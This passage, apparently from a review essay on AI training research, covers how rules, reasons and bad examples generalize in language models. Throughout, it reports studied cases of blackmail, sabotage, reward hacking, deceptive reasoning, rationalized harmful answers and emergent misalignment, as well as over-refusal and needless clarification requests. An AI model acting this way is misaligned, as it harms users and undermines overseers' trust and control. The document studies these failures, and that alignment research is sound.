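Explanations helped much less in a later experiment. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b the same five rules in three versions. The first gave no reason for the rules, the second said that the model's constitution assigned them, and the third derived four of them from the fifth, a rule about supporting America. Asked to explain its choices, the model trained on the third version cited benefits to America, so it had picked up the intended motivation. The researchers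 then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. All three models ended up giving harmful answers at similar rates. Before 92% of those answers, they reasoned that the rules did not apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The figure was 34% for gpt-oss-20b without the rules.

There are two reasons not to treat this as a refutation of Li and colleagues. Rewarding a model for breaking its rules is a much harsher test than placing it in a tempting situation. The training also gave the model a strange reason to avoid serious harm, which was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. A reason based on the harm itself might have been harder to argue around. But Khursheed and colleagues also trained a model without any rule against harm, and it resisted about as long as the others. So any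 resistance the training produced did not come from accepting that rule or the reason for it.

### Correct actions and the reasoning behind them

The strongest evidence that explanations matter in a commercial model comes from Kutasov and colleagues. They began by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant always resisted staged temptations closely resembling the blackmail and sabotage tests. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%, even though every action in the transcripts was correct.

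Next, the researchers generated new transcripts with extra instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets up a conversation, and removed those instructions before training. In these transcripts, the assistant still declined to misbehave but was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation. Training on the best set of these transcripts reduced misconduct to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

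The advice conversations described earlier did equally well with only 3 million tokens, about 1/28 as many. In one of them, a power grid's security architect asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier failure that cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to make approval faster. Nobody threatens or tempts the AI.

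Misconduct rose to only 2% without the step in which Claude improved the users' questions. The effect of the final rewrite of the replies, described earlier, was much larger.

Low scores on these tests might not carry over to situations further from the training data, so Kutasov and colleagues tested those too, using an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of bad behaviour. The model trained on the advice conversations did better on the assessment's overall measure of misaligned behaviour than the models trained on staged temptations, including the one with the most data. Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on staged temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

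These comparisons matter more than the drop from 22% to 3%. A reason not to blackmail an engineer, such as respect for people's privacy and legitimate decisions, also applies in many situations that involve no blackmail. The advice conversations looked less like the tests, but they changed behaviour in more of those situations.

### A negative result from OpenAI

Around the same time, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported that midtraining on documents about well-behaved AIs had little lasting effect. The researchers started with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that choose the right action, and a second on documents in which the AIs choose the wrong one. A third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three copies on mathematics, coding and question answering.

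The three copies ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. The first two scored about the same on most tests with realistic conversations. No two copies differed significantly in their average scores on the tests where models act on their own.

| Study | Documents | Amount | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Discussions of a spec and its reasons | 41 million tokens | Chats that follow the spec | Misconduct down to 5–7% |
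| Kutasov and colleagues | Discussions of Claude's constitution, and stories | over 300 million | General chats | Blackmail down from 65% to 19% with the best mixture |
| OpenAI | Fictional AIs facing a choice | 340 million | Mathematics, coding and questions, without safety training | No clear benefit in realistic tests |

The content of the documents may explain some of the difference. OpenAI's documents gave the AI's reasons for avoiding the alternative, but they described invented characters in particular scenarios, while the other two teams also wrote about the principles of the assistant they were training. The amount of text does not explain the difference, since OpenAI used about eight times as much as Li and colleagues.

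The later training probably matters more. In the cheese experiment, the documents supplied an explanation for what the model later learned from the chats. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so no examples of good conduct followed them. Li and colleagues also got much weaker results from documents alone. Timing may contribute too, because what a model learns last may be more salient. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) suggests this about its own documents on compassion. The type of later training also makes a difference. In Baines and colleagues' trading world, documents about the Charter raised compliance by 34 percentage points when followed by supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 when followed by reinforcement learning on the same task.

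This explanation does not easily account for the results of Kutasov and colleagues, whose documents sharply reduced blackmail when followed only by training on general chats. The benefit of the documents also persisted through reinforcement learning on environments aimed at harmlessness. That is an easier test of persistence than training on mathematics and code, because the reinforcement learning pushed the model in the same direction as the documents.

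The two companies' results are more alike than they appear from their headlines. Blackmail was one of the few tests on which OpenAI's midtraining made a substantial difference. The copy trained on good examples did better than the copy trained on bad ones, but both did better than the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that documents about AI alignment may help by making the subject more salient, whichever action the characters choose. If so, the benefit does not depend on the model adopting what the documents teach.

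### Adapting the method to Gemini

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to apply the approach to Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a short list of desirable traits, then generated documents in which Gemini shows those traits and chats in which it acts on them. Most of the chats were requests for difficult advice. The tests were more varied, and included a therapy client with delusions and an auditor that kept changing tactics over five turns to provoke a lapse.

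Fine-tuning on the chats improved results on all four safety tests, slightly on some and significantly on others. Midtraining helped on most of the tests and often added to the effect of the chats, but the team needed many weeks to get any benefit from it, and early attempts often damaged the model's general abilities. Some midtrained models could list the traits they were supposed to have but did not reliably show them in conversation.

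The team suspects that its early documents failed because they forced isolated traits into every scene. The version that worked best also explained how to balance the traits against each other and when not to follow them. The team did not test this change separately, so something else may explain the better result. But the result is consistent with the idea that a model needs to learn what can defeat a reason along with the reason itself.

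### What else the models may have learned

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrating good behaviour alone. Their comparisons support this, but the better transcripts differed in more than their stated reasons. The most effective extra instructions described an assistant that thinks carefully, admits uncertainty, opposes deception, respects established rules and leaves final decisions to humans. These traits change how an assistant acts as well as how it explains itself. The final rewrite of the advice conversations could also have improved the advice, honesty and tone, not just the reasoning.

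The weaker transcripts also contained some reasons. In one that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce, the assistant refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity and could create unpredictable risks. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every set and got similar results, which rules out the number of transcripts as the explanation. But they did not compare replies of equal quality with the reasons removed or with irrelevant reasons added, so it is unknown how much of the fall from 15% to 3% comes from the reasons.

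Google DeepMind tested a much smaller ingredient of this kind by removing chats in which the assistant began by validating the user's feelings, then retraining the model. The retrained model opened this way in 20% of replies instead of 26%, but resisted a client's delusions about as well as before. So models pick up habits of style from such data, but at least this habit was not responsible for the improvement.

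A model might also have formed an association between its own character and good conduct, without following the reasons at all. Several of Kutasov and colleagues' results point that way:

- Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The reasons against sabotage are the same under any name.
- Fictional stories about admirable AIs reduced misconduct even though they were not about blackmail or similar temptations. Kutasov and colleagues think it possible that any stories about kind and ethical AIs would do.
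- After training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think".

Li and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. According to The Decoder, they found that the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and that mentioning the two together was not enough. That counts against the simplest kind of association, in which a model links cream cheese with America because the two often appear together. But "the assistant likes cream cheese because it is American" is also a statement about the assistant's character, and a model could learn it as a more specific association.

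Baines and colleagues found that a model can mention the right considerations in its reasoning without basing its choice on them. After reinforcement learning, one of their models often used the Charter to narrow down the possible crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in midtraining, and then chose the most profitable crew anyway.

### Whether the change stops where the reason does

The studies so far have mostly tested whether behaviour changes where a reason applies, rather than whether it stays the same elsewhere. In the cheese experiment, Li and colleagues counted how often each model chose the option that fitted its value, so a higher score always looked better. A model that recommended the cheapest climbing rope to a mountaineer would have scored well, although safety should outweigh affordability in that case.

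The tests for blackmail and sabotage have a similar gap, because they measure only misconduct, and less of it is always better. Claude may have been right to refuse to name a threshold for the power grid, since a mistake could black out a city. If training on such replies also made it reluctant to say how long to boil an egg, that would be excess spread, and the tests would not detect it.

Google DeepMind accidentally taught Gemini to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". To teach "appropriate agency", the team had trained the model on examples in which it asked for clarification when a request left something out. Each example was reasonable in isolation, but the set included few questions that needed no clarification. The team explains that too many examples of the form "if X then Y" can teach a model to always do Y.

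A stated purpose can limit how far the effects of bad examples spread, as when a user asks for insecure code to teach a security class. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a deliberate test of such a limit. The team tried to supply a purpose through midtraining, using documents which said that AIs may behave unsafely in a special "quarantine" context, marked by an invented word, so that researchers can study the failures, and that they behave normally elsewhere. The team then fine-tuned a model on harmful advice under that label and tested it without the label.

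The boundary was partly effective. Adding the documents to the label reduced harmful answers to similar questions from 49% to 21%, and misbehaviour on other tests from 41% to 17%. Harmless features of the training replies, such as writing in German, still carried over to unlabelled conversations, as intended. Documents in which the AI only talks about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge in the special context, or behaves there as it does elsewhere, also reduced misbehaviour, but by less. Some of the effect therefore did not depend on the stated purpose.

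The unsafe behaviour also appeared without the invented label. When the researchers told the model in ordinary words that it was in "quarantine mode", harmful answers to similar questions rose to 51%. The figure was 38% for "sandbox mode" and 43% for "simulation mode". O'Brien and colleagues count these as failures, which they are for a developer who wants a safe model. It is less clear whether the behaviour spread further than the reason for it justified. If unsafe behaviour was allowed because researchers could study it without risk, the same reason might cover a simulation. The documents left that open, so we cannot tell from the results whether the model ignored the limits of the reason or extended it to a similar case.

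## Broad spread that the reason does not explain

The quarantine documents at least gave a purpose for the unsafe behaviour. In other experiments, training has changed how models behave in situations that no reason for the training could cover. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident in 2025 and later described in *Nature*.

### Insecure code and the security class

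Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 conversations in which a user asks for help with a Python programming task and the assistant supplies code with a security hole. They then asked the model questions about other things. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) lists some of these questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world and how to make money quickly. The fine-tuned model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes.

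A second model graded every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which kept gibberish out of the count. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports misalignment rates of 20% on eight questions that the researchers had selected and 6% on 48 that they had registered in advance. Most answers were still acceptable, and the rate depends heavily on the choice of questions.

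Suppose the developers trained the model for an ordinary reason, such as to get flawed code for testing a security scanner. That reason covers requests for code and has no bearing on dictators, so nearly all of the wider change would be excess spread. But the model saw only the examples, which also fit a different lesson, to harm the person you are talking to. A model that had learned this lesson would be applying it consistently when it gave a bored user dangerous advice.

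In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same vulnerable code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security class. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone cannot explain the effect. Writing insecure code is helpful when a user asks for it for a class, but careless or hostile when nobody asked for it.

### Where the effect appears

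Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered the request for quick money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers in the training data were wrong, although with code it took three quarters.

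Other results are harder to explain as a lesson about malice. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on conversations in which the assistant has eccentric tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. That model became misaligned, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used people's online answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. Zhang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can overwrite a model's earlier safety training, so part of the broad change may come from losing that training rather than from a new lesson spreading.

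The effect also depends on superficial features of the data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) presented the same content either as advice or as code to complete. The code versions caused less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on those pages did.

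Recovery also depends on the data. Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment with only 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similarly fast recoveries but traces them largely to differences in the length of the training replies. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

Even framing the code as material for a security class does not always reduce misalignment. Nadaf repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code framed as educational. Nadaf also used a more sensitive measure, calculating how the first training step would change the probability of misaligned answers. This did show the expected difference, as insecure code raised the probability more than educational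 code did in 69% of 75 groups of questions. The framing may therefore have an effect in this model too, but one too small to show in its answers.

### A change of character

The most popular explanation is that the training changes the kind of character the model plays. Wang and colleagues looked for such a change with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each active on certain kinds of text. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad fine-tuning. They then turned each one up or down, a technique called steering, to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

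The feature with the strongest effect was one they named "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed them. Several of the other influential features had to do with sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose roughly the following mechanism:

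1. During pretraining, the model learns to imitate many characters, including unpleasant ones.
2. Fine-tuning then rewards bad code or bad advice. Making an unpleasant character more active raises the probability of such replies.
3. The character brings the rest of its behaviour with it, so the model also changes in conversations about other subjects.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turn this into a general account of training. To predict the effect of an example, they ask what sort of character would give that reply to that request. Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character. The same reasoning about odds that applied to the cheese chats then applies to characters:

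$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{code})}{P(\text{helpful}\mid\text{code})}=\frac{P(\text{code}\mid\text{malicious})}{P(\text{code}\mid\text{helpful})}\times\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})}.$$

Suppose a malicious assistant is 50 times as likely as a helpful one to leave an unrequested security hole. Each example of such a hole multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If the user asks for the hole for a security class, both assistants would supply it, so that ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

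Taken literally, the equation predicts too much malice. A handful of examples would make malice almost certain, and 6,000 should produce a model that is always malicious, but the real models misbehaved in a minority of their answers. Marks and colleagues allow for several competing characters, including a sarcastic one, which would weaken the effect. They also leave open how fully characters explain an assistant's behaviour.

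The evidence from steering is fairly strong. Vetter and colleagues tested four openly available models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved ones by turning up single features. Nadaf identified a small set of internal directions associated with reckless characters before any bad fine-tuning. Blocking those directions throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the untouched model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But blocking them also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment cannot show whether the character causes a narrow lesson to spread to other subjects.

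### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues think "evil persona" is the wrong description of the change. They fine-tuned several models on insecure code or bad advice and tested them on 822 prompts from real conversations. They also measured how far the original model's internal representation of each prompt lay from the centre of the training data. The fine-tuned models behaved worse on prompts closer to that centre. The rank correlation between distance and "evilness" averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data.

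They compared this with models they had simply instructed to be evil, where the average correlation was only −0.08 but varied widely between models. The fine-tuned models also did not all share one internal direction for misalignment. In a model trained on bad medical advice, 4.5% of answers were misaligned. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

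These results count against a complete switch to a single evil character, but they don't rule out a character that fine-tuning strengthens mainly in conversations resembling the training data. Similarity to the training data may also partly reflect how open-ended a prompt is. For the advice data sets, though not for insecure code, the closest prompts tended to be open-ended, which leaves more room for a bad answer.

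Similarity in a model's representations is a poor substitute for a reason's reach, as is closeness in a person's network of attitudes. A question about a savings account may resemble bad medical advice because both involve a recommendation. That resemblance could help predict where the model will misbehave, but it gives the model no reason to misbehave there.

### Why the broad lesson may be easier

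Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and co-authors proposed a different explanation in 2026, based on the training process. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises their view as being that models learn the broad lesson because it is easier to learn than the narrow one. According to Zhang and colleagues, this argument is based on measures of how efficient and stable the two solutions are.

A narrow lesson could be harder to learn than a broad one. To give bad medical advice and behave well otherwise, a model has to produce the bad advice and also restrict it to medicine, whereas a generally harmful model doesn't need the restriction. If every training example is about medicine, the restriction never improves the model's score, so training doesn't encourage the model to learn it.

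Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice using different learning schedules, which set how the size of the training steps changes over time. They were looking for a narrower solution, meaning a run that learned the advice at least as well as the others but behaved clearly better elsewhere, and did not find one. This is some evidence that training does not easily arrive at the narrow solution by chance, but weak evidence that no such solution exists, since they varied only the schedule and used one combination of model and data.

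The two explanations are compatible, and a ready-made character may be what makes the broad solution easy. Wang and colleagues also caused misalignment by reinforcement learning, without giving the model any bad replies to copy. They infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Neither explanation relies on a reason that favours the wider change. The model learns the broad lesson because it is easy to learn, and it could learn a good broad lesson for the same reason.

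### Changing what the behaviour implies

Researchers can use this by changing how they frame the examples. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it before testing the model. Tan and colleagues first tried this on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 answered ordinary questions in English, often in capitals.

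They then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the insecure code. The model still learned to write insecure code, and did so even without the instruction, but it was misaligned on other subjects much less often. The same sentence also worked for examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating on a task, and for the eccentric tastes. A similar-looking instruction that mentioned coding but not the flaw had no such effect, so the instruction's meaning mattered.

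Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising. If the model already predicts that an evil assistant will write bad code, training does not need to change the assistant's general behaviour as much. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

The security class and the instruction to be evil both limit the spread, but only the class is a good reason for writing the code. The instruction also doesn't fit an assistant whose only flaw is liking recorder solos. But both explain the behaviour without a general change in the assistant. So if a model writes bad code after such training but doesn't behave badly elsewhere, that doesn't show that it understands what the code was for.

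Standard tests may also miss some of the misalignment, making the spread look narrower than it is. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three remedies, including inoculation, mixing in harmless data, and training on good conversations afterwards. Each remedy could produce a model that passed the standard tests but still misbehaved broadly when the context contained a suitable trigger. Tan and colleagues likewise found that a system prompt about code security could bring the misalignment back.

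### Training on health, improvement in coding

Good behaviour can spread just as surprisingly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI models to show 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. They generated realistic conversations, each with criteria for a good reply, in 12 fields such as medicine, law and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning. A baseline model received the same amount of training without them.

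The model trained in all 12 fields did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. In a stricter test, the researchers trained only on conversations about health and evaluated the model on other subjects. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly, and became significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 points. Jagadeesh and colleagues write on OpenAI's blog that the result initially surprised them, and they compare it to the way bad health data causes broad misalignment.

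They also ran a control that resembles the security class. They kept the conversations from all 12 fields but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the 15 traits. This model showed no significant improvement on any of the ten evaluations they compared, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The improvement therefore depended on what the researchers rewarded, not just on exposure to the conversations.

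To judge whether the gains from health training are excess spread, we have to compare them with the traits. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only training | A trait that would cover the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 | Pursuing the real goal without quietly breaking the rules |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 59.5 | 66.3 | Truthfulness |
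| Questions about alignment | 94.0 | 98.3 | Probably several, depending on the question |
| General misalignment | 84.0 | 87.7 (not significant) | Protecting human safety and dignity |

The 26.4-point gain on reward hacking may be less remarkable than it looks, because traits learned from health examples can apply to a subject as different as coding. A doctor who invents a test result and a programmer who fakes a passing test are both passing off something false as genuine. If the model learned from the health conversations not to do that, the reason also applies to the coding tasks and requires the gain there. Jagadeesh and colleagues similarly say that evaluations which look very different may depend on a common tendency towards honesty.

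Even after the gain, the model scores only 40, a substantial shortfall if the trait covers these tasks. The gain may also depend on how one measures cheating. In a separate analysis of impossible coding tasks, the model trained in all 12 fields misbehaved 47.3% of the time, compared with 49.7% for its baseline.

Other effects of the broader training fit the traits less well. The model refused 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. The developers had designed the conversations to require more than blanket refusal, and one of the traits was to make replies as practically valuable as possible. Unless the extra refusals were warranted, they are excess spread. The model also scored 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on a test of software engineering. These gains are welcome, but fairness and openness to correction are not reasons for a model to become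 better at science or programming.

Refusals also account for some of the apparent improvement in values. When the researchers looked only at cases where neither model had refused, the broadly trained model still scored higher than the baseline on 19 of 20 evaluations. The exception was avoiding deception in written reasoning, where it scored 61.0 and the baseline 61.3. The improvement on reward hacking remained in this comparison, and the broadly trained model refused fewer of those coding tasks than the baseline did.

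The training may also have made the model less likely to generalize from bad examples. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmful medical advice, and did the same with an earlier model that had not been through reinforcement learning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained model's score for medical answers fell by 0.31 and the earlier model's by 0.35. Their scores for general misalignment fell by 0.08 and 0.36, respectively. The harmful effect spread much less in the trained model, but this may be due to reinforcement learning itself rather than the traits, since the earlier model had none.

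### Empathy and false claims

Training a model toward a good value can also change its behavior in ways that the value doesn't justify. Liu and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and co-authors (2026) in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories or give problematic advice.

Suppose a frightened patient has read that a vaccine contains a tracking device. Empathy is a reason to take the fear seriously and answer gently, but it has no bearing on whether the device exists. If developers try to teach a model empathy and it becomes more willing to say that the device exists, its judgement has changed in a way that empathy does not justify.

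If empathy means caring how the patient fares, it counts against agreeing, since a patient who believes the story may refuse a vaccine they need. One could object that empathy counts in favour of agreeing, because contradicting the patient would cause distress. This treats empathy as a wish to avoid upsetting people. On that view, the reason for the change does apply to this case, but the model has given too little weight to the truth and to the harm that a false belief can do.

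Liu and colleagues suggest that good values have such side effects when a model associates them with harmful behaviour. Warm people in the model's training text may also tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. A model that becomes more like them would pick up the agreement along with the warmth, just as GPT-4o may have picked up bank robbery along with bad advice about cars. This explanation is only plausible, because showing that a shared character was responsible would take tests of the empathetic models themselves.

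The same thing could happen to the man who turned against dog fighting. He might come to admire the people who campaign against it and gradually adopt their opinions. They object to pig cages, so he does too, and his reason for opposing dog fighting would have led him to the same view. But if they also distrust vaccines, he will start to distrust vaccines, and the two changes will feel the same to him.

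A model might likewise stop cheating on coding tasks because it has learned that cheating deceives people, or because it now imitates a conscientious professional who happens not to cheat. Both models would behave well on the coding tasks and improve in many other areas. The imitator might also become more formal or hesitant, or take on other traits that the training text associates with such people. So neither the breadth of a change nor its good results can show that the model followed a reason. Showing that requires looking at cases where following the reason and imitating the professional would lead to different behaviour.

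## What narrow spread shows about an update

A change that stays narrow is as hard to interpret as a broad one. Suppose developers train a model on conversations about why dog fighting is wrong, and it now condemns dog fights but still does not object to the pig farm. That could happen in at least four ways, and developers could tell them apart by asking the model more questions.

| Cause | What the model learned | What would reveal it |
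|---|---|---|
| The reason was local | Betraying an animal that people have bred as a companion is wrong | It condemns cruelty to cats in unfamiliar settings, but not cruelty to pigs in any setting |
| A defeater applied | Suffering counts, but people's need for food can outweigh it | It objects to the same cages once nobody needs the meat |
| Only surface behaviour changed | Disapprove when someone mentions a dog fight | It helps to plan a dog fight if the request avoids the usual words |
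| The model failed to apply its principle | Suffering counts | It objects to the cages once someone asks it to compare them with the dog fight |

Whoever asks the model to compare the two cases must not supply the answer. If they explain that suffering matters on farms too, the model may just be agreeing with them. Narrow spread can also have several causes at once, so an answer that reveals one cause doesn't rule out the others.

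People may disagree about whether a change of values should extend to the farm at all. Facts are easier, because when one fact changes, we can often derive what else must change. Researchers who edit the facts stored in language models have therefore studied narrow spread in the most detail.

### What must change when one fact changes

Early tests of knowledge editing checked whether a model repeated the new fact and left unrelated facts alone. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) argued that these tests miss the edit's consequences for related facts. They write a fact as a triple $(e,r,o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Lionel Messi, team, Paris Saint-Germain). An edit $\delta$ replaces the object, here with Inter Miami. Its ripple effect $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$ is the set of triples that the model must add,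 change or delete to match the world after the edit. This set includes Messi's league and may include his country of residence.

Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of test. In their running example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Example question | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | changes |
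| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | changes |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince)? | changes |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | changes |
| Preservation | Which other siblings does Prince have? | stays |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | stays |

The first four tests detect too little spread and the last two detect too much. Cohen and colleagues tried three methods that alter a model's weights, and counted only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model could answer beforehand. Even so, the average scores were only 38% to 66%. The edits nearly always held when the subject was given another name, but models did much worse on logical consequences. After edits with a method called ROME, GPT-J got 54% of these consequences right for randomly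 chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, whose facts have more consequences. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact gave the best results overall.

A low score on these tests doesn't always mean that nothing changed. In a sample of ROME's failures, the models gave the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of cases. Otherwise they responded that they didn't know or gave a wrong answer.

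Newer editing methods have not solved the problem. *SUIT* (2025) tests several editors on 100 RippleEdits cases. One of them, AlphaEdit, scores 100% on aliases, 21% on logical generalization and 0% on compositionality II, and the paper's own method gets similar results. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) measures both kinds of error for five methods on GPT-J. On average, 63% of the facts that should have changed did so, but the edits also disrupted 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same, so a single edit can both fall short and spread too far.

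Correcting an update that spreads too little can make it spread where it shouldn't. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models edited with ROME sometimes give the newly edited answer regardless of the question. The paper's remedy, redundant editing, raised accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 percentage points but made the edits less specific.

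### Facts that a model can state but not use

Suppose a model learns that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. It can name her country but not her country's head of state, even though it can name Japan's head of state. Shi (2026) argues in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* that the model learned the fact of her citizenship in a form it can only repeat, although the error looks like a failure to apply knowledge it has.

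Shi fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on new facts. The models recalled 97% to 100% of these facts and 86% to 91% of the facts needed for the second step of a two-step question, but without written-out reasoning they answered only about 30% of the two-step questions correctly. The right baseline is the 51% to 54% of two-step questions that the same models answered correctly with their original, unedited facts. Much of the shortfall from 100% therefore has nothing to do with the edit, and is probably an ordinary failure to combine two facts the model can recall.

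To explain the rest, Shi looked at the point where the model processes the phrase "the country she is a citizen of". After fine-tuning, one model's internal representation of such phrases was closer to the new answer than to the old one in only 38% of questions. Shi then replaced this representation with the one the model forms when it reads "Japan", and changed nothing else. On fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, accuracy rose from 21–28% to 54–55% in that model, and to between 35% and 51% in the other two. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy. The models could do the second step once they had the new fact in a usable form.

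*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) gives a similar explanation, describing a "routing problem" in which new knowledge sits in early or late layers and doesn't reach the middle layers that the model uses for reasoning. The two papers propose different fixes. In the newer paper's tests, the earlier paper's training method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, while the newer paper's method raised accuracy to between 62% and 71%, higher than the models' accuracy with their original facts.

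Asking a model to reason in steps is an easier test because it needs no access to the model's internals. *RippleCoT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) put the new fact in the prompt, along with worked examples that split similar questions into steps. Vicuna-7B then answered 87.3% of multi-step questions correctly, compared with 33.8% for the best earlier method. Since the fact was in the prompt throughout, the improvement must have come from applying it. For edits stored in the weights, *EngramEdit* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy on two-, three- and four-step questions with its own method, but reduced it at every length with three others. Reasoning can't make up for a badly stored fact, and it may give the model more chances to make a mistake.

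Written reasoning can also reveal something like a defeater. *CRANE* (2026) edited models that reason about images and found that a model may reject a correctly stored fact because the picture contradicts it. Other edits failed when someone rephrased the question. Both count as failures to generalize, but only the failure under rephrasing suggests shallow learning.

### What an ideal reasoner would conclude

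RippleEdits depends on someone being able to list the consequences of an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that this is often impossible. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The new fact doesn't determine which, so a follow-up question about Obama's nationality has no correct answer.

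Even the Prince example has this problem. Cohen and colleagues say Prince's mother should stay the same, but one of the rules they use to generate tests gives siblings the same mother. If Carminowe already has a different mother, one of the two mothers must change, or the siblings share only a father.

What an agent should conclude from a fact also depends on its other beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with Carl Hempel's raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a green apple seems to be evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects remain unobserved. If the apple is the last one, it settles whether all ravens are black, but if many remain, it is very weak evidence. Two rational agents with different background beliefs can therefore draw different conclusions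 from the same apple. A model's surprising reaction to an edit may likewise come from a background belief that nobody checked. What an agent should conclude also depends on the source of the new information and the time it would take to work out every consequence.

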